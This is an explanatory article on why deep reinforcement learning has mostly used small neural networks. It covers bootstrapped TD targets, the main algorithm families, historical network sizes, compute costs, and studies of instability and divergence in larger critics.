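# Why reinforcement learning mostly uses small neural networks

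## How reinforcement learning trains a network, and the question asked in 2021

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to play video games, control robots and, more recently, improve language models. Since about 2013, most of this work has used neural networks, mostly small ones. A typical robot controller has a handful of layers, while image and language models of the same period have a hundred or more. In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) got larger networks to work in two reinforcement learning algorithms, but left open why such networks are unpopular in the rest of the field. Any answer depends on how the algorithms train their networks, and because they do this in different ways, an explanation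 that fits one algorithm may not apply to another.

### Rewards, values and the training target

At each time step the learning program, called the agent, observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It then receives a reward $r$, and the state changes to $s'$. For a walking robot, the state might be a list of joint angles and velocities, the action a set of motor commands, and the reward the forward speed. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their agent the last four screen images of an Atari game as its state, between 4 and 18 possible moves, and the change in score as its reward. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

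A good policy looks beyond the next reward. What it should maximize is the expected discounted return,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

Many algorithms train a second function, the critic, to predict this return. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. A simpler kind of critic, $V(s)$, scores the state alone. Either way there is a difficulty that an image classifier does not face, which is that nobody can supply the correct answers. The agent could wait until the game ends and add up the rewards, but that sum is noisy and arrives late. Temporal difference (TD) learning takes a shortcut. The value of the present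 state and action must equal the reward just received plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so the algorithm trains a critic with weights $\theta$ to make the two sides agree:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - y\big)^2\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma\, Q_\theta(s',a').$$

The difference inside the square is the TD error. The term to look at is the last one in $y$. It is the critic's own prediction for the next state and action, and a target that contains such a prediction is a bootstrapped target. (When the episode ends at this step, $y$ is just $r$.)

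Suppose the critic predicts 10 for the present step, the reward is 1, and the critic predicts 12 for the next step. The target is then $1 + 0.99 \times 12 = 12.88$, so training raises the first prediction. If the next step is really worth only 5, the target should have been 5.95 and the update went the wrong way, but this mistake can't be detected from the loss. Mnih and colleagues noted that these targets depend on the network's weights, whereas the targets in supervised learning are fixed before training begins. Every update to the critic therefore also changes its targets.

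Two devices make this manageable, and both appear in nearly all the off-policy algorithms discussed here. One is the target network, a second copy of the critic that lags behind and supplies the prediction in $y$. The 2015 version of Mnih's Atari algorithm, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, kept a frozen copy and refreshed it from time to time. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, let the copy's weights $\bar\theta$ drift slowly after the critic's instead:

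$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\bar\theta, \qquad \tau = 0.001.$$

They reported that learning without a target network was very poor in many of their environments. The lag slows learning, because a reward takes longer to affect the value estimates of earlier states, but they found that the extra stability more than made up for this. The network still produces its own targets, using a slightly older version of itself.

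The other device is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, often the most recent million. The algorithm trains on random samples from the buffer. Consecutive moments of a game look almost alike, and random sampling breaks up that correlation. The buffer also lets the algorithm use each transition many times.

An algorithm that learns from a buffer is off-policy, because older versions of the policy chose the actions recorded there. An on-policy algorithm learns only from data that the current policy has just gathered, then discards it. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) identified on-policy learning as one reason deep reinforcement learning needs so much data, because it requires new samples for nearly every change to the policy. But they acknowledged that on-policy training tends to be more stable.

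### Three ways to obtain a policy

The simplest route needs no separate policy network. Mnih and colleagues' Atari algorithm, the deep Q-network or DQN, trains a critic and then takes the action with the highest Q-value:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q_\theta(s,a).$$

The network has one output per action, so a single pass gives all the Q-values and the agent can easily choose the action with the largest. During training it sometimes makes a random move instead, to keep exploring. The critic's target also assumes the best action is chosen, using $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ as the value of the next step.

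That works for a joystick but not for a robot arm, whose actions are continuous numbers, because finding the best action would mean solving an optimization problem at every time step. Limiting each motor command to a few settings does not help much. Lillicrap and colleagues pointed out that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has $3^7 = 2187$ actions, and fine control needs many more settings.

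Policy-gradient methods instead train a policy network directly, with weights $\phi$, to output probabilities of actions. They try actions and raise the probability of those that turned out well. The score-function gradient expresses this as

$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\, \hat A\right],$$

where the advantage $\hat A$ measures how much better the action turned out than the state's average prospects. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated it from up to $k$ real rewards and a critic of states:

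$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

So these methods also bootstrap, through the $V(s_{t+k})$ term, although real rewards make up more of the estimate as $k$ grows. The critic only supplies a number that scales the update, and no gradient flows from it into the action.

Their algorithm, A3C, ran many copies of the agent in parallel, which gave varied data without a replay buffer. A2C is the version in which the copies update in step. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI, uses each fresh batch for several rounds of updates. Repeated updates on one batch can wreck the policy, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between an action's new and old probability and removes the incentive to move it outside a narrow band:

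$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\right].$$

For small changes to the policy, the gradient of this objective is the score-function gradient. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit set at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without it.

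DDPG, the algorithm of Lillicrap and colleagues, exploits the fact that the critic is itself a neural network and therefore differentiable. An actor network $\mu_\phi(s)$ outputs an action, the critic scores it, and the chain rule shows how to change the actor's weights to raise the score:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q_\theta(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\phi(s)}\ \nabla_\phi \mu_\phi(s)\right].$$

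The first factor is the slope of the critic with respect to the action, and the second propagates that slope back to the actor's weights. Together they give the gradient through the critic. This route needs a more accurate critic than the other two. DQN only needs the best action to have the highest estimated value, and A2C and PPO only need a reasonable baseline. The DDPG actor follows the critic's slope even when it is wrong, and the TD loss trains the critic's values, not its slope.

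TD3 and SAC refine this scheme. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that training an actor this way pushes it toward actions that the critic overrates. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics, uses the smaller of their two predictions in the target, and updates the actor less often than the critics. SAC adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, which helps exploration. Its actor computes an action from the state and a sample of random noise, so the action is still a differentiable function of the actor's weights. Haarnoja and colleagues mentioned the score-function gradient as the typical solution, but chose to differentiate the critic because that gives an estimate with lower variance.

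| Algorithm | How it obtains the policy | What the critic scores | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Action with the highest Q-value | State and action | Off-policy |
| A2C, PPO | Score-function gradient | State | On-policy |
| DDPG, TD3, SAC | Gradient through the critic | State and action | Off-policy |

### What counts as a large network

A network's depth is its number of layers, its width is the number of units in each layer, and its parameter count is the number of adjustable weights. Two neighbouring layers of width $n$ have about $n^2$ weights between them, so the parameter count grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width. DDPG's network for state vectors has hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and the connections between them account for 120,000 of its roughly 130,000 parameters.

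A deeper network can have far fewer parameters than a shallower one. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compare a network with 4 layers of 2,048 units, which has about 35 million parameters, to one with 32 layers of 256 units, which has only about 2 million. (Parameter count grows quadratically with width and linearly with depth, though the paper states the reverse.) A "larger" network can therefore mean a wider one or a deeper one, and results for one may not apply to the other.

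Wang and colleagues put the usual depth at 2 to 5 layers for agents that learn from state vectors, such as joint angles. In 2018, the network for SAC's walking robot had two hidden layers of 256 units. *Learning to traverse convective flows at moderate to high Rayleigh numbers* (2026), which applies SAC to movement through convecting fluid, still uses that size for every network. Agents that learn from images have additional convolutional layers that turn the image into a short vector for the actor and critic.

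According to *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026), leading language models have around 100 layers, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had six years earlier. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind these models, contains an attention step and a small feedforward network, so the gap in depth between language models and reinforcement learning networks is wider than 100 layers against 5 suggests.

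Even the "large" networks of reinforcement learning are tiny by the standards of language modelling. Bjorck and colleagues started from actors and critics with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which have about 1 million weights between them. They replaced these layers with four blocks in the critic and two in the actor, each with about 4 million weights.

The blocks used two techniques that had made deep networks trainable elsewhere. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes $h + F(h)$ and only has to learn a correction $F$. It also gives gradients a direct path back to the early layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, the 2015 paper that introduced residual networks, reported that networks without these connections got worse on their own training data when they became too deep, which rules out overfitting as the cause. With residual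 connections, which add no parameters, the paper reported training a network of 152 layers.

Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. For each input it takes the outputs $x_j$ of a layer, subtracts their mean $m$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies a learned gain $g_j$ and shift $b_j$ to each unit, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets out:

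$$y_j = g_j\,\frac{x_j - m}{\sigma} + b_j.$$

*Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced its technique because the gradients in one layer depend heavily on the outputs of the layer before. Bjorck and colleagues combined layer normalization with residual connections in blocks of the form $x + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1\,\mathrm{norm}(x))$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The feedforward part of a transformer uses the same design.

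### The question and its scope

Bjorck and colleagues observed that performance in computer vision and language processing had come to improve more or less steadily with model size. Reinforcement learning had not shown the same trend. Their study considered only certain algorithms, and they called "why large architectures are not popular in RL in general" an outstanding question.

Small networks were the norm in SAC and DDPG too. Larger networks made both algorithms unstable until spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input, steadied the training. The 2021 paper attributed the instability to the gradient through the critic. That cannot explain the small networks in DQN, which has no actor, or in A2C and PPO, which do not train their actors with gradients through the critic. Yet the paper also cited evidence that overly large networks do badly in policy-gradient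 methods.

The 2021 experiments covered only part of the question. To limit computation, the researchers tested only agents based on SAC and DDPG, on simulated control tasks with images as input. They enlarged only the layers after the convolutional ones, and listed Atari and board games among the settings still to try. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described adding parameters in deep reinforcement learning without losing performance as a challenge, though it cited several newer designs that had managed it.

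Large networks could be "not popular" for two different reasons. They may fail when people try them, or they may work but people don't bother with them because a small network already solves the task and runs faster. A benchmark score for a repaired algorithm provides some evidence about the first reason but little about the second.

The question concerns networks trained from scratch, which start from random weights and learn everything through reinforcement learning. Today's language models also undergo reinforcement learning, but by then they are already enormous and have learned most of what they know from pretraining on text, where the next word supplies a fixed target. According to Wang and colleagues, the conventional wisdom is that large systems should be trained mostly by self-supervised learning, which draws its targets from the data itself, and only fine-tuned with reinforcement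 learning. The usual argument is that a single reward at the end of a long sequence of actions provides very few bits of feedback, and a large network trained from scratch would have to set millions of weights from them.

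## Small networks as the default, 2013 to 2020, and the exceptions

The first Atari network was small partly to save computation. Mnih and colleagues reduced each raw Atari frame, a 210 by 160 image in 128 colours, to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale. Their network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 256 units. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls this network simpler than most in supervised learning. The 2015 version of DQN added a third convolutional layer and had 512 units in its last hidden layer. It has 1,693,362 parameters, 95% of them in the connections into those 512 units.

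Networks for robot control started out much smaller. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, and tested it on swimming, hopping and walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that became the standard test bed. The swimmer's policy had 364 parameters and the walker's 8,206. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced SAC, gave every network two layers of 256 units, which was large by comparison.

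| Network | Hidden layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2013 | 2 convolutional (16 and 32 filters), then 256 units | about 680,000 |
| DQN, 2015 | 3 convolutional (32, 64 and 64 filters), then 512 units | 1,693,362 |
| TRPO, robots, 2015 | 30 to 50 units per layer | 364 to 8,206 |
| TRPO, Atari, 2015 | 2 convolutional (16 filters each), then 20 units | 33,500 |
| DDPG, state vectors, 2015 | 400 and 300 units | about 130,000 |
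| DDPG, images, 2015 | 3 convolutional (32 filters each), then 200 and 200 units | about 430,000 |
| PPO, OpenAI's code, 2017 | 64 and 64 units | about 5,000 (policy for a one-legged robot) |
| SAC, 2018 | 256 and 256 units | about 100,000 (policy for a four-legged robot) |

Later researchers mostly copied these sizes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) used the same layers as the 2015 DQN, and *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used the same layers for every algorithm it compared, changing only the outputs. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used code library, gives PPO two layers of 64 units, SAC two layers of 256, and TD3 one layer of 400 followed by one of 300. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still uses the 2015 DQN layers as its worked example, and *Learning Without Time-Based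 Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) still uses SAC's two layers of 256.

Researchers have a good reason to copy earlier network sizes. If a new algorithm runs on the old network, any improvement must come from the algorithm. But as a result, hardly anyone finds out whether another size would work better. Larger sizes also spread by copying. In *D2RL*, Sinha, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) traced the 1,024-unit layers common in image-based control to a single 2019 agent, whose layer size three other agents copied. One of the three was DrQ, which Bjorck and colleagues set out to enlarge.

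### What happened when researchers changed the size

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, compared three network shapes that were common at the time. They trained four algorithms on two simulated MuJoCo robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah, for 2 million steps with five runs per setting. PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper and 2,201 on HalfCheetah when its policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units, but only 61 and −1,180 when the layers had 400 and 300 units.

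The other results followed no clear pattern. Enlarging PPO's critic instead of its policy lowered its score slightly on Hopper (to 2,704) and more on HalfCheetah (to 1,523). In one implementation of DDPG, the larger actor scored higher on HalfCheetah (5,579 against 4,198) and slightly lower on Hopper. ACKTR, another policy-gradient method, improved on Hopper with a larger policy but fell from 1,930 to 152 with a larger critic. Many of the smaller differences could be luck. When Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly.

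PPO's collapse is too big for that, and a footnote in the paper suggests a cause. Each update to the large policy changed its action probabilities 33.5 times as much as an update to the small one, measured by KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. On Hopper, the small policy has about 5,000 weights and the large one about 126,000, and a learning rate that suits the small policy can be far too high for the large one. Henderson and colleagues suggested that a large network might need a different learning rate or clipping limit. So the experiment shows only that a large policy fails with a small policy's settings. Still, anyone who switched to a bigger network and changed nothing else would have had good reason to switch back. Andrychowicz and colleagues' larger study of on-policy methods in 2020 also found that overly large networks hurt performance.

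SAC had trouble with deep networks. On Ant, a four-legged MuJoCo robot, Sinha and colleagues found that two hidden layers worked well. One was too few, four slowed learning, and eight also made training unstable. *Recomposing the Reinforcement Learning Building Blocks with Hypernetworks* (2021) reports that SAC also scored best with a medium-sized critic. On HalfCheetah, it scored 6,229 with a small critic, 10,225 with the standard one and 8,853 with a large one. On Ant, the corresponding scores were 2,735, 3,323 and 2,100. These results suggest that the standard size was a sensible choice for a plain network.

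Sinha and colleagues could use four layers once they fed the original input into every hidden layer alongside the previous layer's output. They reasoned that each layer can only lose information about the input, so a deep plain network may have lost something important by its last layer. That may be part of the explanation, but preserving information is not enough on its own. Residual connections also carry the input forward, yet in their image-based tests a residual version did worse than the original two-layer agent on all six tasks after 100,000 steps.

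In *Can Increasing Input Dimensionality Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Ota, Oiki and colleagues (2020) left SAC's actor and critic unchanged and put another network, OFENet, in front of them. OFENet learns to predict the robot's next observation from the current observation and action, and SAC receives its internal features as input. On Ant, the actor's input grew from 111 numbers to 351, and the best score rose from 5,953 to 8,086. Widening SAC's own layers to reach the same parameter count helped less. When they removed the prediction task and trained the whole system on reward alone, scores were much lower. The extra layers needed a better training signal than reward to be useful. The next observation is a fixed target, and it supplies 27 numbers to learn from, excluding the contact forces, which OFENet does not try to predict, while the reward supplies only one.

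In *A Framework for Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up that first circulated in 2021, Ota, Jha and Kanezaki (2024) varied width and depth separately, training SAC on Ant with 1 to 16 layers of 128 to 2,048 units. Wider networks did better at almost every depth, but adding layers did not consistently help. The benefit of width is hard to reconcile with the large critic's poor score on Ant in the hypernetworks paper, although that score varied a lot between runs (2,100 ± 1,322). The results suggest that "large networks fail in reinforcement learning" was too broad a conclusion to draw from experiments with depth.

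### Did the tasks need large networks?

Perhaps small networks persisted because the standard tasks were easy. The best evidence comes from linear policies, which have no hidden layers. A linear policy multiplies the observation $s$ by one matrix and adds a bias to get the action, $a = Ws + b$. For MuJoCo's Humanoid, which has 376 observations and 17 motor commands, such a policy has 6,409 parameters.

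A policy does not need many parameters to make the simulated humanoid run. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained linear policies with a policy-gradient method and got results competitive with neural networks on the standard MuJoCo tasks, including Humanoid. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies without gradients. Their method picks a random change to the policy's weights, runs the robot with the change added and then with it subtracted, and shifts the weights toward whichever version scored better. One of their policies scored over 11,500 on Humanoid, the highest published score at the time. SAC with its standard networks reached 6,093 in tests by Ota and colleagues, though on a later version of the task and with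 a different amount of training data.

These results are limited evidence that small networks are enough. Rajeswaran and colleagues pointed out that the standard tasks start the robot in almost the same posture every time, so a policy can succeed by learning one narrow gait. Training from varied starting positions produced policies that could recover from large pushes. Random search also has no critic, so its success with a small matrix doesn't show whether a small network can predict total future reward, as a critic must. In Sinha and colleagues' tests on Ant, improving only the critic's architecture helped SAC much more than improving only the actor's.

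A network may also need more capacity to learn a skill than to store it. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained DQN on ten Atari games, then trained smaller networks to imitate it. A student with a quarter of DQN's parameters outperformed its teacher, one with 7% matched it, and one with 62,000 parameters (4%) reached 84% of DQN's score. In *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun and Fazli (2019) trained the teacher and student at the same time and, in some games, reduced the student to 1.7% of the teacher's size.

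Yet Rusu and colleagues reported that smaller DQNs do considerably worse when they learn the games directly. They argued that a learning network must represent a series of policies before it reaches the final one, and must learn quickly from rare successes. Their evidence that smaller DQNs do worse is weaker, because the 2013 agent they cite had a smaller network but also lacked the target network of the 2015 version.

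The easier benchmarks left larger networks little room to improve. Tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a common set of simulated control problems, have a maximum score of 1,000. After 500,000 steps, standard SAC with state vectors as input already scored 976 on catching a ball in a cup and 973 on reaching for an easy target, and the deeper networks of Sinha and colleagues could hardly improve on those scores. The gain was also small on Hopper, where Ota and colleagues combined OFENet, 2,048-unit layers with many shortcut connections, and parallel data collection, but raised SAC's best score only from 3,317 to 3,467.

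On Humanoid, the same combination raised the score from 6,093 to 14,858. Part of this gain came from the extra data collected by running 64 copies of the simulator in parallel. Without parallel collection, and with the same 3 million environment steps as ordinary SAC, the larger agent still scored 10,720. In a separate test on Ant, cutting the layers from 2,048 units to 256 hurt performance significantly. Researchers have since found further gains from larger critics on harder humanoid tasks. Easy tasks can therefore explain why nobody missed large networks on Hopper, but on Humanoid the usual agents would have done better with larger networks.

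### The cost of acting

Unlike an image classifier, which can train on a dataset that somebody else has collected, a reinforcement learning agent has to run its own network to choose the actions that produce its data. A slower network can therefore mean less data per hour as well as slower updates. Without parallel collection, the larger agent of Ota and colleagues ran 15.4 environment steps per second, each with one gradient update, compared with 43.9 for standard SAC. A million steps took about 18 hours instead of 6. *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) also notes that OFENet's gains come with considerable extra complexity.

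The problem is worse when many copies of the agent collect data on ordinary processors. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, built at DeepMind. Many actors play the game and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the network on faster hardware and sends back new weights. The learner's policy has changed by the time the data arrive, so IMPALA reweights the data to correct for the difference. The learner can process a deep network efficiently, but each actor still has to run it on an ordinary processor. The extra computation was worthwhile in this case, because moving from the shallow network to one with 15 convolutional layers raised the median score on 57 Atari games from 93% to 192% of human performance. The deep network was still small, with about 1.6 million parameters.

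In *Efficient Transformers in Reinforcement Learning using Actor-Learner Distillation*, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2021) used a large transformer to learn and a small recurrent network to act, continually training the small network to imitate the transformer. On tasks that required memory, this kept most of the transformer's advantage in learning from few samples while acting at the small network's speed. If slow acting were the only obstacle to using large networks, this method would largely remove it.

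A legged robot's policy must also run quickly. It typically issues commands about 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each decision. Recent controllers are still mostly small. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trained humanoid controllers whose actors have layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, or a few hundred thousand weights. But *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) scaled a humanoid controller from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters. At 50 decisions a second, a feedforward network that size needs about 2 billion multiplications per second, which is a light load for the graphics processors such robots can carry. The control rate would rule out a network the size of a large language model, but it doesn't explain why people stopped at layers of 256 units.

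For agents that learn from images, Bjorck and colleagues measured the computing resources used on a Tesla V100 graphics processor. They compared DrQ's usual actor and critic, which have two hidden layers each, with their largest version.

| | Usual networks | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in training | 4.05 GB | 4.73 GB |
| Time per training step | 98 ms | 125 ms |
| Memory when acting | 50 MB | 247 MB |
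| Time per action | 1.19 ms | 1.35 ms |

When Bjorck and colleagues enlarged the networks of image-based agents but left the convolutional layers unchanged, training memory rose by 17% and training time by 28%. The convolutional layers account for most of the memory and time. Acting time barely changed because Python's overhead on the CPU outweighed the network's own computation. Agents that use state vectors have no convolutional layers, so enlarging their networks would increase memory use and training time by a larger proportion, and acting would slow down more on CPUs. Computation and memory use are a reasonable explanation for small networks in those settings, but not for the image-based agents.

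### The large networks of 2017 to 2019

A few projects in this period used large networks and trained them on far more data than a typical laboratory could generate. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had about 159 million parameters. Most of them belonged to a single recurrent layer of 4,096 units, so the network was very wide but not deep. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with PPO over ten months, using a batch of about 2 million frames every two seconds. Each second of training used about as many frames as an entire standard MuJoCo experiment. To handle the computation needed to choose actions, they ran the game on ordinary processors and the network on a separate pool of graphics processors.

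AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters, of which it needed only 55 million to play. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, then trained it for 44 days with reinforcement learning against a league of other agents (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). AlphaStar therefore did not learn from scratch, and it resembles today's language models more than DQN or SAC.

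Both programs used score-function gradients, so neither trained its policy with a gradient through the critic. Their critics did use partly bootstrapped targets, which shows that bootstrapping does not rule out a large network, at least when fresh data are nearly unlimited. It is hard to conclude more because nobody trained the same networks on an ordinary budget.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and used a residual network of 20 blocks, later 40. Each block has two convolutional layers with 256 filters, so the two networks have roughly 24 million and 47 million parameters. The smaller one trained for three days on 4.9 million games of self-play, and the larger one trained for 40 days on 29 million.

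The network takes a board position and outputs move probabilities $p$ and a prediction $v$ of who will win. Before each move the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, using $p$ to decide which moves to explore and $v$ to judge the positions it reaches. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of probabilities $\pi$, usually better than $p$ because the search has looked ahead. When the game ends, every position in it gets the label $z$, which is $+1$ if the player to move went on to win and $-1$ otherwise. Training then minimizes

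$$L(\theta) = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the last term keeps the weights small.

A bootstrapped target includes a prediction for the next state, so it passes on any error in that prediction. AlphaGo Zero uses the result of the game, $z$, as the value target for every position, so the target for move 99 contains no prediction for move 100. The network does influence its targets, because it chooses the moves and its value estimates guide the search, but once a game ends, $z$ stays the same however the weights change.

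With targets like these, architecture mattered in the same way as in image recognition. Silver and colleagues trained several networks on one fixed set of self-play games and found that residual connections added more than 600 Elo points, enough to win about 97% of games against the version without them. The networks did not collect their own data or supply their own targets, so this was supervised learning on the output of a reinforcement learning system. The result shows that deep networks are not inherently unsuited to predicting values and choosing actions.

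## Targets made by the network itself

AlphaGo Zero avoids bootstrapped targets, but DQN, DDPG and SAC rely on them. Researchers have known since the 1990s that such targets can make learning unstable. The basic theory predicts that larger networks should be more stable. If the instability instead gets worse as networks grow, it could explain why even algorithms without an actor, such as DQN, use small networks.

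### A two-state example

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) starts from a classic example of the danger that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. The example has only two states, A and B. A always leads to B, and B leads back to itself until the episode ends. The reward is always zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The critic has a single weight $w$ and predicts $w$ for A and $2w$ for B.

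Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 0.1, and the algorithm trains only on A. The prediction is $w$ and the target is $0 + 0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, so the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(1.8w - w) = 1.08\,w.$$

The update moves the prediction for A toward its target, but because both predictions use the same weight, the prediction for B rises twice as much. This raises the next target. After 50 updates, both $w$ and the TD error are about 47 times their starting values. With this step size, any discount factor above 0.5 makes $w$ grow.

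Training on B shrinks $w$. The prediction is $2w$ and the target is $1.8w$ (ignoring the chance that the episode ends), so each update multiplies $w$ by 0.96. An on-policy agent spends most of its time in B, and two updates on B are enough to cancel one on A. An off-policy algorithm may instead train on the two states equally often, in which case $w$ grows by almost 4% with each pair of updates.

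The example combines bootstrapped targets, off-policy data and a critic whose predictions share weights. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, call this combination the deadly triad. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the result as a self-reinforcing loop that can push value estimates to infinity. A target network alone doesn't prevent this. Van Hasselt's team note that the weight in the example still diverges with a target network, but more slowly. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that learning converges for critics that are linear in their weights, but the proof requires a modified target network update and a penalty on large weights.

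If each state has its own weight, $w_A$ and $w_B$, training on A changes only $w_A$, which settles at $0.9\,w_B$. Training on B multiplies $w_B$ by 0.99 each time, so if the algorithm trains on both states, in any proportion, both predictions shrink to zero. Even partly separating the predictions can prevent divergence. When van Hasselt and colleagues added one more trainable weight $u$, so that the predictions became $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$, the values rose sharply at first but then converged to zero.

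A larger network has more room to treat different states separately. If shared weights were the whole problem, making the network larger should help.

### Whether larger critics diverge more

Van Hasselt and colleagues made this prediction explicitly and tested it with variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They tried 336 combinations of settings, running each combination three times on each game for about 20 million frames per run. Their four networks ranged from about 44,000 parameters to 2.7 million, and the second largest had the same hidden layers as the 2013 DQN.

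Rewards in these tests lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The researchers called an estimate beyond this limit "soft divergence". With plain Q-learning, which has no target network, soft divergence occurred in 53% of runs with small networks and 67% with larger ones, the opposite of what they had predicted. Double Q-learning reduces overestimates by choosing the next action with the current network but taking that action's value from the target network. Its rate of soft divergence was about 10% at every network size.

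Network size mattered much less than the amount of bootstrapping. With plain Q-learning, 94% of runs diverged in this sense when the target used one real reward before the critic's prediction, compared with 21% when it used ten. The estimates never grew without limit. Many passed a million but later fell back below 100, as in the example with the extra weight.

The larger networks were less stable under plain Q-learning, but the two largest scored best. DQN users already had target networks and double Q-learning, so this kind of instability gave them little reason to keep their networks small. Still, the largest network had only 2.7 million parameters, and the runs lasted a tenth of the usual 200 million frames.

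Size is more clearly associated with divergence in SAC, at least when the algorithm makes many updates per environment step. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained SAC on Walker2d, a two-legged MuJoCo robot, with 16 updates per step. They stopped a run if the critic's loss passed 100 million or its average value estimate passed a million. None of 24 runs with the standard two layers of 256 units passed either limit in 40,000 steps, but all ten runs with layers of 2,048 units did. The wide networks also trained on batches eight times as large, so width may not be the only cause.

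At four updates per step, 31 of 64 wide Walker2d runs diverged within 80,000 steps, but none did on HalfCheetah, Hopper or Humanoid. None of the 32 Walker2d runs with layer normalization in the critic diverged, whereas 17 of the 32 matching runs without it did. But the runs with layer normalization learned less in the time available. In the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, the median return was 85 with it and 252 without it.

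### Errors that add up over long tasks

Bootstrapping can also limit the accuracy of a critic that never diverges. Each of the critic's estimates adds its own fitting error to the error in the next state's estimate, so in a long task small errors can add up over thousands of steps.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with a simulated combination lock. The states form a line, and in each one the correct action moves the agent forward while the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary DQN, which uses one real reward per target, with a version that uses 64. Both must learn the same correct values, but the 64-step version passes predictions back through a chain 64 times shorter. As they lengthened the lock from 256 states to 4,096, ordinary DQN's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's. DQN has no actor, so the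 cause cannot be a gradient passed through the critic to an actor.

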